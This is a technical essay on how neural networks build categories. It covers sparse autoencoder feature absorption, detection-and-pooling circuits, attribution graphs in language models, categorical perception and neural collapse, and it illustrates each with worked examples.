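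The resulting categories are often easier to name than those of single units. Solinsky and Pakhomov cite a dictionary of 34 million features that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, in which one feature responded to passages about the Golden Gate Bridge. In their own experiments on the small language model Pythia-70M, they found features for plural nouns. Removing these features from the subject of a phrase such as "the men in the park" made the model produce singular verbs. Removing those for singular nouns had less effect, which suggests that the model marks the plural and defaults to the singular.

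However, some other features appeared on plural nouns but did not affect the verb. Shi and colleagues also report that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary can split a category that a smaller one represents with a single feature. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, give the example of "math" splitting into features such as "algebra" and "geometry". In an autoencoder for the language model Gemma-2-2B, they found one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". Such splitting does little harm if researchers can find all the features and count the category as present when any of them is active.

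Absorption is harder to notice. In another autoencoder for the same model, one feature seemed to represent "starts with S", but it did not respond to "short"; a feature for the word "short" did. This feature's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's was, but its activation was about five times as high, so it supplied a similar amount of "starts with S" information.

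The model used this information to spell the word. Ablating the "short" feature strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" part of the feature's direction, ablating the feature no longer had a significant effect.

The penalty that isolated the boar also explains absorption. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have directions of length 1 at right angles. The word "short" always involves both, and representing it with two features incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single feature in the combined direction reduces the penalty to 1.41λ, and the general "starts with S" feature can stay inactive. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model with four categories. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only together with another.

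Absorption appeared in every language-model autoencoder tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. Changing the dictionary size or sparsity did not solve the problem. A feature that seems clear can therefore have unexplained gaps, where it fails to activate on inputs that fit its category. Looking only at the inputs that activate it would not reveal these gaps.

### Attempts at repair

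Several recent methods try to preserve general categories. *Tree SAE* (2026) trains an autoencoder to learn parent and child features together. *C²R* (2026) attributes splitting and absorption to the usual practice of rewarding sparsity separately for each input, and adds a penalty that encourages consistency across inputs. It reports significantly less of both than leading alternatives, with no loss of reconstruction quality.

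Theoretical work suggests that the problem will be hard to eliminate while training rewards sparsity. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) finds that separate parent and child features are unstable in nearly all arrangements. Absorption stabilises them by turning the parent feature into one for "none of the other subcategories", so absorption is a special case of splitting. According to *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026), splitting results from categories that often occur together and can arise even in small dictionaries, so using a smaller dictionary does not reliably prevent it.

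Too strong a penalty can also erase the narrower categories. *HiPACE* (2026) calls this absorption as well, although here a general feature such as "fruit" replaces features for apples, bananas and pears. Suppose k kinds of fruit are present and each differs from the shared direction by an amount α. Using one general feature avoids k − 1 penalties but loses detail worth kα², so it is cheaper when

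λ > α²k/(k − 1)

For two fruits and α = 0.5, the switch occurs at λ = 0.5. The calculation assumes an idealised model of the data, but it shows that the granularity of a dictionary's categories can depend on the penalty researchers choose.

### The case for single units

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons were unfair to single units. Many used the output of the MLP layer, whose coordinates belong to the residual stream, instead of the activations of the units inside the layer. These output coordinates have no special role, so each can easily mix several categories.

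Researchers tested the language model Llama 3.1 8B on sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject. They ranked components by their estimated effect on the choice of verb, kept the highest-ranked ones and replaced the activations of the rest with averages. Selecting from MLP units required about one-hundredth as many components as selecting from MLP outputs. With a better method of estimating effects, about 200 units were enough to preserve the model's behaviour almost perfectly, and removing those units almost eliminated it. Selecting from autoencoder features did not require fewer components than selecting from MLP units.

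This makes single units a good basis for tracing how a model performs a task, and using them avoids the reconstruction errors of an autoencoder. But it doesn't show that each unit responds to only one category. A unit that responds to plural subjects and to something unrelated would seem to respond only to plural subjects, because the test sentences never include the unrelated thing.

Some autoencoder features are nearly copies of single units. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes two autoencoders with 262,144 features each, trained from different random starting weights on the same MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B. Only 4.4 per cent of features closely matched a single unit, but these accounted for 19 per cent of feature activity.

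About 83 per cent of the features that matched a unit reappeared in the second autoencoder, compared with 1.2 per cent of the others. The test required a close match for each feature, so it would miss a category that the second autoencoder had divided differently. Even so, most features depended on the random start, so it is risky to treat any single feature as a category that the model uses.

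## How several layers build a category from parts

A category often takes several layers to form, whether it ends up in one unit or in a direction. Much of this process consists of two operations, detection and pooling. In detection, a unit responds to a combination of parts, such as two eyes above a snout. In pooling, a unit responds if any of several variants is present, so that position, pose or wording no longer matters. These are the "both" and "either" rules of the knife unit, applied one after the other.

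### Why the two operations have to alternate

Take a strip of four pixels, two of them lit (1) and two dark (0). The category is "the lit pixels are neighbours", wherever they are. One detector covers each pair of neighbours, and a pooling step takes the largest result:

d₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), d₂ = ReLU(x₂ + x₃ − 1), d₃ = ReLU(x₃ + x₄ − 1)

p = max(d₁, d₂, d₃)

| Strip | Member? | One detector, d₁ | Pooled pixels, max(x) | Detection, then pooling, p |
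|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0110 | Yes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0011 | Yes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1010 | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0101 | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1001 | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The single detector never responds to a non-member, but it misses two of the three members. Pooling the pixels gives the same answer for every member and non-member. Only the combination of detection and pooling is both selective and invariant.

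No single weighted sum can be positive for both members, 1100 and 0011, but not for either non-member, 1010 or 0101. Each pair adds up, pixel by pixel, to 1111, so the weighted sums of the two members must have the same total as those of the two non-members. If the members' sums were both positive and the non-members' sums were not, the totals would differ.

The order of pooling and detection matters as well. Suppose a network first takes the larger of x₁ and x₂ and the larger of x₃ and x₄, then requires both results to be 1. It accepts 1010 and rejects 1100, because pooling has discarded whether both inputs in a pair were 1, which detection needed.

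Alternating conjunction with pooling also saves units. If a face has three parts and each can appear in five positions, detecting every arrangement separately takes 125 units. Detecting each part in each position takes 15 units, pooling takes 3 and the final conjunction takes 1, for a total of 19. However, the final unit may also respond when all the parts are present but in the wrong places. Pooling over small neighbourhoods and repeating the cycle limits this problem, because each round then tolerates only a little more variation.

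Lynch and Mallmann-Trenn (2019), in *Learning Hierarchically-Structured Concepts*, proved that depth can be necessary in a simple model of parts and wholes. In their model, a concept has a fixed number of parts, each part has its own parts, and a network should recognise the concept when enough parts are present at every level. They showed that recognising a concept with two levels of parts takes at least two layers if the network must tolerate missing parts.

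For example, suppose a concept has three parts with three details each, and recognition requires at least two of the three details in at least two of the three parts. Four details are enough if they are split two, two and none, but five are too few if they are split three, one and one. Averaged over all rearrangements of the details, a single weighted sum depends only on how many are present and changes linearly with that number, so it cannot be above the threshold at four and nine but not at five. If recognition required every detail, one unit that responds only when all nine are present would be enough. In this model, more than one layer is therefore needed because recognition tolerates missing details.

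### Locke's triangle

The philosopher John Locke wrote in 1690 that the general idea of a triangle must be neither right-angled nor equilateral nor any other particular kind, but "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley ridiculed this in 1710, since nobody can picture such a figure. Berkeley and David Hume thought that people reason about one particular triangle and let it stand for the rest. This doesn't explain how the mind finds suitable examples, which Hume attributed to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul".

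Buckner, in *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), argued that deep convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image, offer an answer to both puzzles. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Members of everyday categories differ in a few recurring ways that do not affect membership, such as size, position and rotation.
2. Having a general idea does not require a mental picture. It requires a representation in which members are more alike than they are like non-members.
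3. Filters detect a feature in a particular form. Pooling passes on the strongest response among nearby filters, so later layers receive the feature without its exact position or form.
4. Repeating these steps over many layers produces the required representation, and training finds the filters from examples, without a definition of the category.

On this view, the general idea of a triangle is a region in the network's space of representations. It covers "all" triangles because every kind falls inside it, and it is "none" of them because it does not depict any one figure. Hume's puzzle concerns the reverse process, going from the general idea to a particular figure. Researchers had trained networks to do something similar by generating new pictures of chairs from many angles, although pooling discards some detail that the generating network has to fill in.

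Buckner's main evidence is that such networks found chairs in cluttered photographs with 50 to 70 per cent accuracy. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had earlier given chairs as an example of something no vision program could find. Triangles turned out to be an easy case, as researchers quoted in the newsletter Dynamically Typed found triangle detectors within the first five layers of one image classifier.

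One objection is that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function, given enough units. Buckner replies that such a network might be too large or too hard to train, and cites a calculation in which convolution reduced the computation needed for edge detection by a factor of about 60,000. Another objection is that some networks do well without max-pooling, the usual pooling step. The reply is that something must still combine the variants. The strip example supports this, because at most one of its three detectors is active, so an ordinary weighted sum of them would work as well as the maximum.

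Adversarial examples are harder to dismiss. A change that people barely notice can make a network confidently assign an image to the wrong category, and the same altered image often fools other networks. Buckner, who also claims that these networks model the visual cortex, answers that a model at this level of detail need only cover natural images. I think that is a fair defence of a rough model of the brain, but a weaker defence of the claim that the network has acquired the category, since a network that had acquired the category "chair" should not misclassify a chair because of a change people barely notice.

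The comparison with the brain has a second weakness. It began with two types of cell in the cat's visual cortex, one that responds to an edge in a particular place and one that still responds when the edge shifts. Later work confirmed the two patterns of response but not the two patterns of wiring that the networks copy. Buckner therefore makes a more general claim instead, that the cortex alternates linear and nonlinear steps. Buckner also doubts that a network could learn highly abstract properties through convolution and pooling alone, such as the number of items in a set, which doesn't change when the items are reordered.

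How much of this the network learns from experience is also debatable. Programmers build in the assumption that small shifts do not matter by sharing filters and adding pooling. Buckner considers this assumption general-purpose, useful for many categories, so the account remains empiricist in a modern sense. *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025) discusses Buckner's later book, which extends the same kind of empiricism to many human and animal abilities.

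In *Throwing light on black boxes*, López-Rubio makes a related claim about convolutional networks and about generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones. He argues that both build internal states that people interpret as complex visual categories, so neither is the black box that critics describe. Researchers have to follow the connections to find out whether the network uses these states.

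### Curves and dog heads in InceptionV1

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied how layers build categories from parts in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. They call a group of units and the weights between them a circuit. A unit for cars, for example, has weights that make it respond to windows at the top of its part of the image and wheels at the bottom.

Their best-tested example is a family of units that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different angle. These units get much of their input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. The weights from an early detector to a later one with the same orientation form a five-by-five grid, with strong positive values along a curve and small negative values or zeros around it. The later unit therefore responds to matching pieces of curve at each point along its own curve. The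 weights from early detectors with the opposite orientation are negative.

Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these units detect curves. They optimised images to activate the units, collected photographs that activated them, and tried drawn curves on various backgrounds. When they rotated a photograph, one unit's response faded as the next unit in the family began to respond. They also worked out from the incoming weights how the units detect curves, checked that later units used the output for shapes such as circles and spirals, and set weights by hand that largely reproduced the behaviour.

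*Curve Circuits* (2021) took the last test further with a hand-built network whose curve units responded much like the learned ones across a range of radii and angles. This is strong evidence that the rule is sufficient to make a curve detector, but it does not show that the many small unexplained weights have no effect. *Curve Detectors* reports finding curve units in every vision model explored in detail, not only InceptionV1.

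InceptionV1 has a four-layer circuit that detects a dog's head whether it faces left or right. In the first three layers, one pathway detects parts of left-facing heads, a mirror-image pathway detects parts of right-facing heads, and each inhibits the other. Units in the circuit's final layer take positive input from both pathways, so they respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this "unioning over cases".

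Made-up numbers show what the inhibition adds. Let l and r be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head:

L = ReLU(l − r), R = ReLU(r − l), D = L + R

A left-facing dog might give l = 1 and r = 0.3, because some fur fits both directions. Then L = 0.7, R = 0 and D = 0.7. A jumble of eyes and snouts pointing both ways gives l = r = 1, so D = 0. Without the inhibition, the final unit would score 1.3 for the dog and 2 for the jumble. The circuit works somewhat like exclusive-or, and it keeps the arrangement of the parts until pooling can safely discard the direction.

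The weights into the final units also depend on position. Their positive regions extend from the centre in different directions for left-facing and right-facing heads, so the snout ends up at the same point in both cases. An earlier unit that detects a head with a neck responds only when the head is on the correct side.

There is less evidence for this circuit than for the curves. Olah and colleagues rely on the weights, optimised images and photographs, and leave a stronger test, editing the weights, for later. If they are right, silencing the left pathway should weaken the response to left-facing heads and slightly strengthen the response to right-facing ones (from 0.7 to 1 in the example). The effect might be only partial, because signals from some parts of the head also reach the final units by more direct routes.

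### Attribution graphs

Language models need different tools, because their units mix more categories and attention heads move information between words. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They used attribution graphs, a method that their companion paper *Circuit Tracing* introduces:

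1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates the output of the MLP layers. Theirs had 30 million features.
2. Run a prompt through this replacement model. Add an error term wherever it differs from the original, and copy the original's attention patterns without trying to explain them.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, and remove the weak contributions.
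4. Group features with related meanings by hand.
5. Change the features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

One graph shows the model building a category from parts when the category is not named in the prompt. The prompt describes a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain, a headache and abnormal liver tests, and the model has to suggest another symptom to check for. Features for these findings fed into features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and those fed into features for its other symptoms. The model suggested visual disturbances. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, it instead suggested decreased appetite, which fits an alternative diagnosis.

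Pregnancy contributed most to the pre-eclampsia features, followed by blood pressure. The graph only records what contributed on one prompt, so it does not show whether both findings are necessary. Removing each in turn, as in the knife example, would help distinguish a conjunction from a sum that does not require both.

Other features combine detection with pooling over contexts. One responds when a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 must be added. It was active in the sum "36+59", in tables of astronomical measurements, and in journal references, where the year of publication depends on the volume number and the year the journal started. In one reference, replacing this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

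### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked the model in English, French and Chinese to complete a sentence with the opposite of "small". The early layers contained features for particular words and languages. These activated features for smallness and for opposites that were shared across the three languages, and the shared features then activated others for largeness. Near the output, the features for largeness combined with features for the prompt's language to select the right word.

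The middle layers pool over wordings, and the last layers detect a conjunction of meaning and language. The early layers also perform detection, because the French word "contraire" reaches the model as several tokens, which it has to combine before the shared features for "opposite" can respond.

Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three simplified graphs. The researchers then changed one part of the calculation at a time.

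| Part changed | Features replaced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | "Opposite" with "synonym", in the middle layers | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Word | "Small" with "hot", in early features at that word | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Language | One language with another, in the first few layers | The same answer in the new language |

The replacements for the first two came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. This is much better evidence of a shared category than finding the same features active. However, the intervention on the operation had to be unnaturally strong. The answer changed only when the synonym features reached about four times their normal activation, and the researchers set them to six times.

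Lindsey and colleagues measured how often languages share features by comparing paragraphs with their translations. For each layer, they calculated the intersection over union of the two sets of active features and compared it with the value for unrelated paragraphs. Overlap was greatest in the middle layers and low in the earliest and latest layers. It was also greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts.

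Lindsey and colleagues nonetheless describe English as the default output of a multilingual representation. The shared features for largeness often had stronger direct effects on "large" and "big" than on the equivalent words in other languages, which depended more on language-specific features.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are a biased sample of successes. Even the successful graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. In the French example, the step from "opposite" to "large" works partly by changing which tokens the attention heads attend to. The graph treats attention as fixed, so it omits one of the most important steps in the circuit.

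The transcoder can also get the number of steps wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested the method on a toy model whose true circuit was known. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step connections that gave the same output, and the usual sparsity penalties encouraged this. The paper reports preliminary signs of similar discrepancies in real language models. A direct link in a graph may therefore hide intermediate categories.

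Other groups have since applied the method to open models, as Neuronpedia describes. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages and again found highly similar features across languages, followed by language-specific decoding. Shared features therefore also appear outside the one commercial model, although this result depends on the same kind of transcoder.

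### From plural nouns to plural verbs

Researchers can trace a simpler chain, for grammatical number, without a replacement model. Pythia-70M receives "men", "children" and "dogs" as separate tokens with no visible ending in common. Solinsky and Pakhomov found several of the plural features described in the last section in the first MLP layer. Another feature, in the embeddings, seemed to mark only plural nouns for people, such as "children".

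They also traced how the category reaches the verb. In phrases such as "the dogs that the woman sees", they replaced the value of a plural feature at "dogs" with the value it had for "dog". This strongly changed a last-layer feature at "sees" that helps select a plural verb, so attention heads must have carried the information from "dogs" to "sees". The larger models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results.

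One of their failures involved a late-layer feature that reliably produced plural verbs when they forced it to a high value, so it looked like part of the circuit. In ordinary runs, however, it followed the number of the wrong noun ("woman" in this example), and the model did not use it for this kind of agreement. Forcing a feature shows what effect it can have, but researchers also have to check its normal activity before concluding that the model relies on it. The same caution applies to the synonym features that needed six times their normal activation.

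### The sport an athlete plays

Plural nouns behave alike in sentences, but nothing in the names "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" shows that both men played basketball, so a network has to memorise it. A team at Google DeepMind studied how a language model does this for baseball, basketball and American football players with two-token names. They narrowed the task down to five MLP layers, which identified the right sport for 86 per cent of a filtered set of names.

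The input to these layers is roughly the vector for the first name plus the vector for the surname. This causes the same difficulty as the strip of pixels. The vectors for "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" add up to the same total as those for "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan", so a single unit that responds to both players must also respond to at least one of the swapped names.

Detection and pooling would solve the problem here too. One unit could detect each full name, for example with

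ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1)

where each name counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. A later unit could then respond to any basketball player on the list. The arithmetic is the same as for the pixels, but the detectors for neighbouring pixels cover every possible member, whereas these cover only the names that the network has memorised.

The DeepMind team first tested a version of this idea in which individual units recognise a name in one step and supply everything the model has stored about the person. Three results counted against it:

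- Blocking the connections between the five layers reduced performance, so the layers were not simply working in parallel.
- The team removed units one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. A unit's importance for one fact said almost nothing about its importance for another, except for two facts that were both years.
- For units that directly affected the answer, the team measured how much more they responded to a full name than the separate effects of its two halves would predict. In the median case, the unit's own activation function produced only about 23 per cent of this excess. Earlier layers had already produced the rest.

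The team then considered a two-stage process in which early layers turn each name into a distinctive pattern, unrelated to those of similar names, and later layers look up the sport for that pattern. The pure version of this hypothesis was also wrong. If it were right, a probe would have failed to read the sport until the lookup began, but its accuracy rose gradually from layer to layer. Known names also produced larger outputs than unknown ones already in the early layers. However, the MLP layers did go 60 to 70 per cent of the way towards removing the simple additive structure of the names, and the probe improved markedly between the fourth and fifth layers. A looser version may be right, though the team calls it extremely hard to falsify.

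One unit in the fifth layer responded more to baseball players than to other athletes. When a random baseball player was paired with a random athlete from another sport, the unit's activation was higher for the baseball player 89 per cent of the time. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, so the model used the unit. The unit was probably polysemantic, because it also responded to unrelated text such as the word "External" in the heading "External Links".

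By the usual measures, this memorised category looks much like one based on shared parts. The probes also worked on names left out of their training. But those athletes had appeared in the model's own training data, so the result shows that the model stores the sport of different players in a common form, not that it could work out the sport of an athlete absent from that data.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport a named person plays. For Michael Jordan, features specific to him supported "basketball", while a more general group of features promoted the name of any sport. For "Michael Batkin", a name the model did not recognise, it apologised and gave no answer. When the researchers strengthened features that normally signal a known answer, the model named a seemingly random sport for Batkin, sometimes chess.

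## How layers draw members of a class together and pull classes apart

In the athlete study, a probe for the sport became gradually more accurate from layer to layer. Distances between activation vectors can show this kind of change without a probe. If two dogs look as different in the input as a dog and a wolf do, a layer that helps separate dogs from wolves should bring the two dogs' vectors closer together relative to those of the dog and the wolf.

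Psychologists first found this pattern in people. In categorical perception, two stimuli from different categories are easier to tell apart than two equally distant stimuli from the same category. In 1957, Alvin Liberman and colleagues tested American English speakers on synthetic syllables that changed in equal steps from "ba" to "da". Listeners were better at telling a "ba" from a "da" than two versions of "ba" that differed by the same amount. Later studies found similar effects for colours, faces and musical intervals, and in other animals.

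### Morphing a 4 into a 9

In *Categorical Perception* (2021), Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal adapted the experiment to neural networks:

1. Make a series of images that gradually turns one class into another. Averaging the pixels of a 4 and a 9 would only superimpose them, so the researchers used an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. They mixed the codes of the two digits and rebuilt an image from each mixture.
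2. Run the series through a classifier and record each layer's activations.
3. Measure the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between neighbouring images in each layer.
4. Repeat the measurement on the same network before training.

A layer shows categorical perception if the distance peaks near the point where the classifier changes its answer. In a network with two hidden layers (the layers between input and output), the distances from the digit 4 to the digit 9 were fairly flat before training and peaked clearly afterwards. In a network with three hidden layers, the average over many pairs of digits peaked in every layer, most strongly in the deepest.

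Convolutional networks developed the effect in later layers. The researchers trained one on 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs, then showed it a series of images that changed from a dog to a cat, then to another cat, another dog and back to the first dog. The last hidden layer separated neighbouring images only where the species changed. The first layers did not separate images more at those points. They responded most when a tongue appeared in the dog's mouth, which changed many pixels but not the class.

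A second measure, the categoricality index, needs no morphed images. It compares the distances between images of the same class with the distances between images of different classes, and is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. In the first layers of VGG16, a classifier with 16 layers of weights, the index was close to that of an untrained network. It was highest in the last two hidden layers.

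A peak close to the output is weak evidence about how a network forms categories. Any good classifier's output has to switch near the category boundary, so a layer that nearly reproduces the output will show a peak there too. Peaks in earlier layers are more informative.

### Why sensitivity should peak near the boundary

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, argue that training to classify noisy signals should produce this effect.

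1. The usual training loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Its average is lowest when the network's probabilities match the true ones.
2. The excess over this minimum has two parts. One is the information about the class that the layers lose before the output. The other is the error in converting the last hidden layer's activations into probabilities.
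3. Later layers cannot restore lost information. Minimising the first part therefore means maximising the mutual information between class and activations, which is how much the activations reduce uncertainty about the class.
4. Suppose that one feature, x, determines the class probabilities, and that many slightly noisy units encode it. The mutual information is then approximately

I(class; activations) ≈ I(class; x) − ½ ∫ [F_cat(x) / F_code(x)] p(x) dx

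5. Here p(x) is how common each value of x is. The neural Fisher information, F_code, measures how much the activations change, relative to their noise, when x changes slightly. The categorical Fisher information, F_cat, measures how much the class probabilities change:

F_cat(x) = Σ P′(y|x)² / P(y|x)

where the sum runs over the classes y, and P′ is the rate of change of P with x.

6. To keep the loss low, the network should be most sensitive where F_cat is largest, which is usually near the boundary.

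The last step assumes a limit on total sensitivity, since otherwise the network could raise F_code everywhere. F_code should be proportional to F_cat if the activations can carry only a limited amount of information about the input, or to the square root of F_cat if the average of F_code is fixed instead.

For example, let x run from wolf to dog, and let the probability of "dog" be P = 1/(1 + exp(−2x)). This is the correct probability if wolves and dogs are equally common and their values of x are normally distributed with means of −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1. P changes with x at a rate of 2P(1 − P), so F_cat = 4P(1 − P).

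| x | Probability of "dog" | F_cat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (boundary) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.01 |

An error of 0.1 in x changes the probability by about 5 percentage points at the boundary but about a third of a point at x = 2, so precision matters more at the boundary. The ease of telling two neighbouring inputs apart is proportional to √F_code. If F_code matched F_cat, the same small step would be about 3.8 times as easy to detect at the boundary as at x = 2.

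This argument depends on noise. In the example, the logarithm of the odds of "dog" is exactly 2x, so a noiseless layer could pass x on unchanged and the output layer could still calculate the correct probabilities. The loss would then be as low as possible without any stretching at the boundary. The derivation also assumes that there are far fewer relevant features than units, and that training uses the full distribution of the data instead of a finite sample. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal call the assumptions restrictive but expect the conclusion to hold more widely.

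They tested it on the digits with a network that had two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units, with noise added to the second. Along a series of 31 images that changed from a 4 into a 9, F_code after training was largest near the boundary between the two classes, averaged over ten training runs. The cosine distance between neighbouring images followed almost the same curve, which supports using it as a substitute for F_code in the earlier experiments. The activations of many individual units also changed most steeply there. The test is a better check of where F_code peaks than of whether it exactly matches F_cat, because the true class probabilities of a half-formed digit are unknown.

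If one class varies more than the other, F_cat peaks inside the more variable class rather than exactly on the boundary. The difference is small in one of the paper's examples, where the classes have means of −1 and 1 and standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.9. The formulas give a boundary at −0.09 and a peak at about 0.00. The difference can be large when the classes overlap heavily. With standard deviations of 1 and 2, the boundary is at 0.24 and the peak is at 0.81.

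### Neural collapse

The Fisher argument concerns small steps along x and does not say how far apart whole classes end up. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured this in image classifiers. They used three types of network and seven data sets, and continued training long after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training images. Four changes occurred together in the last hidden layer:

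- The activations for each class shrank towards their average, the class mean.
- The class means became equally long and equally far apart, measured from the average of all the classes.
- The output weights for each class came to point in the same direction as its mean.
- The network's choice came to match a simple rule, which is to pick the class with the nearest mean.

For C classes, the evenly spaced arrangement gives every pair of class means a cosine of −1/(C − 1). The means of three classes form an equilateral triangle, with cosines of −0.5, and the means of ten classes have cosines of about −0.11.

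Collapse is an extreme form of invariance, since every training photograph of a dog produces nearly the same activations. It also makes the two designs compared earlier, the weighted sum and the distance to a prototype, choose the same class, because the class means have equal lengths and the output weights point along them. But the class means are also evenly spaced, so the activations no longer show that dogs resemble wolves more than trucks.

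*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) shows that the average cosine between class means is poor evidence of even spacing. Vectors measured from their own average must add up to zero. If the vectors for C classes also have equal lengths, their average cosine is −1/(C − 1) however they are arranged. Suppose the means for "dog" and "wolf" lie at the two corners of one short side of a long rectangle, and those for "car" and "truck" at the two corners of the other. The average cosine is −1/3, the same as for four evenly spaced classes. Papyan and colleagues also found that the angles between different pairs of means became more equal, so their evidence does not rest on the average alone.

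Collapse may not extend to new images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a standard classifier's activations collapsed on the training images but not on test images. In several settings, more collapse in training was associated with worse test performance, although Papyan and colleagues had found that performance on new images improved as collapse progressed. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* also concludes that measurements in deep networks and in the inferior temporal cortex do not support collapse to a single point per class.

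*Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers* (2022) describes how to look for partial collapse in earlier layers by calculating each layer's class means and the spread around them. Parker (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, found some collapse in most hidden layers, usually more in deeper ones. Almost all the reduction in variation within classes happened in the shallower layers, while the angles between class means kept widening with depth. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) proves for a simplified model that variation within classes can decrease from one layer to the next.

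The categoricality index compares distances within classes with distances between them, so a layer that shrank both by the same factor would leave the index unchanged. Parker's result therefore need not conflict with the low categoricality of VGG16's first layers.

### Why language models keep variation within categories

For a language model, the classes are the possible next tokens, and the members of a class are the contexts that the token follows. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, explain why full collapse is unlikely in these models. Spacing C classes perfectly evenly takes at least C − 1 dimensions, but their models had 29,233 classes and at most 1,024 dimensions. Some tokens are also far more common than others, training usually stops early, and one context can have several continuations. For example, in the children's stories they used, a comma follows the opening "Once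 upon a time" in only about three quarters of cases.

They nevertheless found partial collapse in small models of up to 205 million parameters. As parameters and training increased, variation within classes fell relative to the distances between classes, and the class means became more evenly spread. The output weights did not become better aligned with the means.

Abrahao measured how much variation remains near the end of 14 trained language models. In 13 of them, differences between contexts with the same next token accounted for 79 to 91 per cent of the variance, and differences between ten broad categories of token accounted for 4 to 12 per cent. In GPT-2 XL, the shares were 69 and 28 per cent. The shares showed no consistent trend with size between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, so larger models do not seem to be approaching full collapse.

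Some of this variation is necessary. "The barking" makes "dog" much more likely than "cat", while "The purring" does the opposite. If both contexts produced the same vector because an animal comes next, the model could not give them different predictions. Abrahao proves that, for categories with two members, the spread within a category must be at least proportional to the information context provides about which member comes next. In real models, the average vectors for different tokens in a category were also more spread out when context provided more of this information. This held in all 16 combinations of four models and four ways of forming categories.

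Similarities between categories can appear early in training and then fade. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers to give each combination of colour and shape its own label. At first, the representations of red circles were closer to those of red squares than to those of blue stars, although the labels did not indicate which combinations shared a colour. With enough training and capacity, the combinations became almost evenly spaced. The spacing was generally most even near the output, and earlier layers could still reflect shared colours and shapes.

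Real language models only partly follow this pattern. In Abrahao's measurements of the Pythia models, the share of variance that lay between broad categories peaked at 15 to 21 per cent within the first thousand training steps, then fell to between 5 and 7 per cent. In four of the six model sizes, it later grew by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8.

### From 9 to 10 and from 99 to 100

*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) looked for categorical perception of numbers. The study put the numbers from 4 to 20 into sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed" and averaged each number's hidden states over four sentences. It then compared two predictions for the distances between these averages. The first was the difference between the numbers' logarithms, and the second added a fixed amount to that difference if the numbers had different numbers of digits.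 A similar test used 13 numbers from 70 to 130.

The second prediction fitted better in every main layer analysed across all six models. The table shows how much the extra term raised the rank correlation with the measured distances.

| Model | Boundary at 10 | Boundary at 100 | Model's answers changed near 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.023 | 0.319 | No |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.032 | 0.305 | Test uninformative |
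| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.060 | 0.268 | No |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 0.063 | 0.279 | Yes, at 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.035 | 0.162 | Yes, at 11–12 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.087 | 0.476 | No |

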